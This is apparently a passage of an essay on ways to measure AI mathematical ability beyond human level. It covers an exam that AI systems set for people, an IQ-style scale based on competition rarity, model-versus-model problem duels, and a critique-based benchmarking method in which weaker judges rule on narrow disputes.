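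All these tests still depend on people to choose the problems. The essay *Measuring ASI*, published in February 2026, proposes reversing the roles. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) Its author reasons that people can write exams only about what they already know, which is why they can test children and animals but not something far smarter than themselves. An AI would pass AI's First Exam if it wrote a test for people that met three conditions:

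- No human can answer the questions, even an expert using search engines, software and other AI models.
- People can verify the answers and easily understand them once they see them.
- The AI has the answer key.

According to the essay, any AI that could do this would obviously be a superintelligence.

These rules have a loophole, because it is easy to make a question hard by hiding the answer inside it. For example, we could multiply 89 by 97 and ask someone to find the two factors of 8,633, which would take only a little patience. But if each factor is a prime number with 300 digits, a laptop can still multiply them instantly, while no publicly known method lets ordinary computers recover them in a reasonable time. Anyone can check the answer by multiplication. A hash function, which turns any text into a short, scrambled code, works just as well. The code is easy to compute but practically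 impossible to reverse, so a teenager could pass by publishing the code for a random sentence and asking for the sentence.

On 23 February the author closed this loophole with a fourth condition, that the AI must be able to solve its own test without the answer key. A reader suggested that another AI, or a new copy of the same one, should be able to solve it. Under the author's rule, factoring a huge number is a fair question only if the AI can do it without having chosen the factors. Another reader proposed factoring a number of about 600 digits as a test. This would be a remarkable feat for an AI on ordinary hardware, but a large enough quantum computer could also do it, using a method that people worked out in the 1990s, and nobody would call that computer superintelligent.

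The author tried the exam on two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, with a prompt that contained the first three conditions. Both wrote that they were not superintelligent, and both relied mainly on hidden information.

Gemini wrote a problem whose answer is a 20-word sentence about AI. The first letters of the words must spell the start of a quotation from Alan Turing, the letters must be worth 204 points in Scrabble, and the numerical codes that computers use for the characters must add up to 14,048. Gemini's answer begins "Many algorithms can hold infinite networks" and gets worse as it goes on. Many other sentences might meet the same conditions, so a person could write a better one and still fail to match the key. The key is also slightly wrong, because the codes add up to 14,048 only if the first letter is a small *m*. With the capital *M* that Gemini wrote, the total is 14,016.

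Opus wrote five questions, but after trying to answer them it concluded, "I cannot reliably be my own answer key." One question asked for the rule behind a list of ten words. Opus stated a rule about the order of the consonants, tested it on the first word, ANCHOR, and found that it failed. For a question about a historical figure, it named the mathematician Johann Heinrich Lambert but wasn't sure that he fitted all the clues. It could only estimate the answer to a question about prime numbers, and it had no answer to another question.

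Those models are now well out of date. The essay suggests that an unproven conjecture might make a good exam question, and by July Claude Fable 5 could have set a suitable one by asking for a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. It had found a counterexample without an answer key, no human had found one, and anyone can check it by hand.

But the exam doesn't establish that Fable is a superintelligence. Lander and Parkin, two people with a good computer, could have passed the same way in 1966 by keeping their counterexample to Euler's conjecture secret for a while. Meeting the four conditions shows that somebody knows one thing nobody else does, which is a much weaker claim than that they are smarter than everybody else.

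People can also write questions with short solutions that are extremely hard to find. Examiners at Moscow State University did this in the 1970s and 1980s to keep out Jewish applicants. Those applicants had to answer under pressure in an oral exam. The First Exam's requirement is much stricter, because experts must fail even with every available tool. It is also hard to confirm that a question meets this requirement, because somebody has to persuade good mathematicians to spend a long time on it, and their failure shows only that they didn't find the answer in the time they had.

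Requiring answers that people can easily understand creates a different problem. This condition excludes the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody can yet follow, but accepts the Jacobian counterexample. If the hindsight argument is right, the answers that pass are the ones that will look easy afterwards, so an AI might pass the exam without impressing its examiners.

The essay doesn't claim that the exam can measure AI below the level of superintelligence, and says it is enough to know what success would look like. The exam also can't rank the AIs that pass it, which would require some kind of scale.

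### An IQ for machines

In the summer of 2026, one writer proposed a scale based on how rare a human would have to be to match an AI. IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so each score corresponds to a certain rarity. About one person in 40 scores above 130, for example. We can also count the people who can do something and read the equivalent IQ off the curve.

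American mathematics competitions supply the counts. About 4.1 million people are born in the United States each year.

| Achievement | Americans per year | Rarity | Equivalent "maths IQ" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying for the AIME, a national contest | About 7,000 | 1 in 600 | 144 |
| Making the national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad | 6 | 1 in 680,000 | 170 |
| Winning a gold medal there | About 5 | 1 in 820,000 | 171 |
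| Getting a perfect score there | About 0.5 | 1 in 8 million | 177 |

In July 2026 several AI systems got perfect scores at the Olympiad, so their maths IQ on this scale is at least 177. We can't tell from this scale how much higher it is, or which of the systems is best.

A harder contest would help, but only up to an equivalent IQ of about 195, which is where the most able of the world's roughly eight billion people would score. The curve is based on how many people can match a result, so it has no score for a result that no human had matched, such as Fable's on the Jacobian conjecture.

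The numbers below that point are unreliable too. Most Americans never enter these competitions, so the counts measure interest and training as well as ability. Perfect scores are so rare that one more or fewer in a decade would change the result. Calling the number an IQ also suggests a general ability that AI may lack, as the undergraduate's IQ-test program lacked it.

### Duels between models

Once no human is comparable to AI systems at mathematics, the systems can still be compared with one another, as chess programs are. The closest mathematical equivalent to a chess match may be a contest in which each side sets problems for the other. In 1535 Antonio Maria Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia to such a contest. Each deposited thirty problems with a notary, and whoever solved more of the other's within fifty days would win. Tartaglia solved all thirty of Fior's problems, and Fior solved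 none of Tartaglia's.

*MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) revived the idea with 19 models. Each model wrote 30 problems and tried to solve the others' problems. When solvers disagreed with a problem's author, another AI model decided whether the problem made sense and which answer was right. Rasch's formula then turned the results into ratings.

GPT-5.4 was the best solver, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best author. The other models solved Gemini's problems only 63% of the time on average. *Ask-E* (2026) tests problem writing directly. In its test, a model questions two weaker or equally strong solvers and then writes a problem of a chosen difficulty for them.

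Stronger models wrote harder problems. Of the problems written by the two newest models, 27.6% were too hard for at least one of the three best earlier solvers, compared with 8.0% of the problems written by the other models. The contest can therefore become harder without human help. But 39% of the problems were solved by every model, so they could not be used to tell which model was better.

The ratings also aren't calibrated to human ability. Xu and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one model, Grok 4.1 Fast, a rating of 1500. A new model rated 2500 would be far stronger than Grok, but the ratings could show whether it was better than mathematicians only if some mathematicians took part too. A much stronger model might even be underrated. If its problems were too hard for the model that settles disputes, that model could reject good problems or choose the wrong answers.

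### Grading what people can't fully check

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, a method for settling disputes when people can no longer write hard enough questions or judge whole answers. It relies on the fact that one alleged mistake is often much easier to check than a complete solution. Suppose a 50-page proof depends on the claim that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n*. A critic points out that when *n* is 40, the result is 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A judge can confirm this without reading the rest of the proof.

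Each round has one model as the author and another as the answerer.

1. **The author writes a question and answers it.** The answerer can object that the question makes no sense or that the author's answer is wrong. If the judges agree, the question is thrown out. This stops authors from winning with impossible questions.
2. **The answerer responds.** If it can't produce an answer, the author wins.
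3. **The author accepts the answer or attacks it.** An attack must identify a specific error or a missing step. If the author accepts the answer, the answerer wins.
4. **The two models debate the alleged error.** Each gets up to five turns.
5. **The other models vote.** A unanimous verdict stands. Otherwise people decide, and they look only at the disputed point.

An answer counts as correct unless someone shows that it is wrong. Each model gets separate ratings for answering questions and for writing them. These ratings are calculated from the results with a formula much like Rasch's, in which a question's difficulty depends partly on its author's skill.

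Marro and colleagues tried this with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, and 44 areas of mathematics. Each model wrote one question in each area, 352 in total, and the other seven tried to answer it. That gave 2,464 question-answer pairs, of which 1,897 were usable.

The ratings for answering put the models in roughly the same order as three mathematics contests did, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.85. (A correlation of 1 would mean exactly the same order.) Ratings based on some of the questions also predicted the winner on the others 92% of the time, compared with 65% for always betting on the more common outcome.

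People ruled on 61 disputed claims, and each model then judged the same claims. GPT-3.5 agreed with the people on 93% of them, at least as often as any of the stronger models, even though it was by far the worst of the eight at answering questions and wrote a valid question in only 8 of the 44 areas. This suggests that judges can settle narrow disputes between systems much more able than themselves, which is what people would have to do with a superhuman AI.

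This evidence is indirect, though, because people could still understand these questions. GPT-3.5 stood in for humans, and GPT-5.2 for a superintelligence. Disputes about superhuman mathematics might depend on points that no person could follow, however narrow.

People also saw few of the disputes. Authors claimed there were errors in about 620 answers. The panels of models unanimously upheld 566 of these claims and rejected 10, leaving 44 for people to decide. If all the models on a panel made the same mistake, the wrong verdict stood. Authors also accepted 1,201 answers without a challenge, and any of these with an error they missed counted as correct.

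Even in this experiment, the method left little room for higher scores. When Gemini 3 Pro wrote the questions, the other three leading models won every time. Only GPT-5.2's questions gave the leading models much trouble, and they still won between 84% and 93% of those rounds. Letting models write the questions keeps a test difficult only if some model can write questions that the best models fail.

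For mathematics, Lean now offers a stronger guarantee. In November, mathematicians relied on independent proof checkers for the Riemann proof and didn't have to trust Claude. This showed that Marro and colleagues were wrong to argue in February that formal proofs would not solve the problem because people would have to trust the AI that wrote any proof too long for them to read.

Critiques are still useful where no Lean proof exists, as with more than half of the manuscripts that OpenAI released in October. A specialist might not have time to read a 200-page paper, but could check whether another AI was right about an error on page 73. If the critics found nothing, the proof might still be wrong, and Marro and colleagues accept that future critics may refute an answer that today's critics could not.
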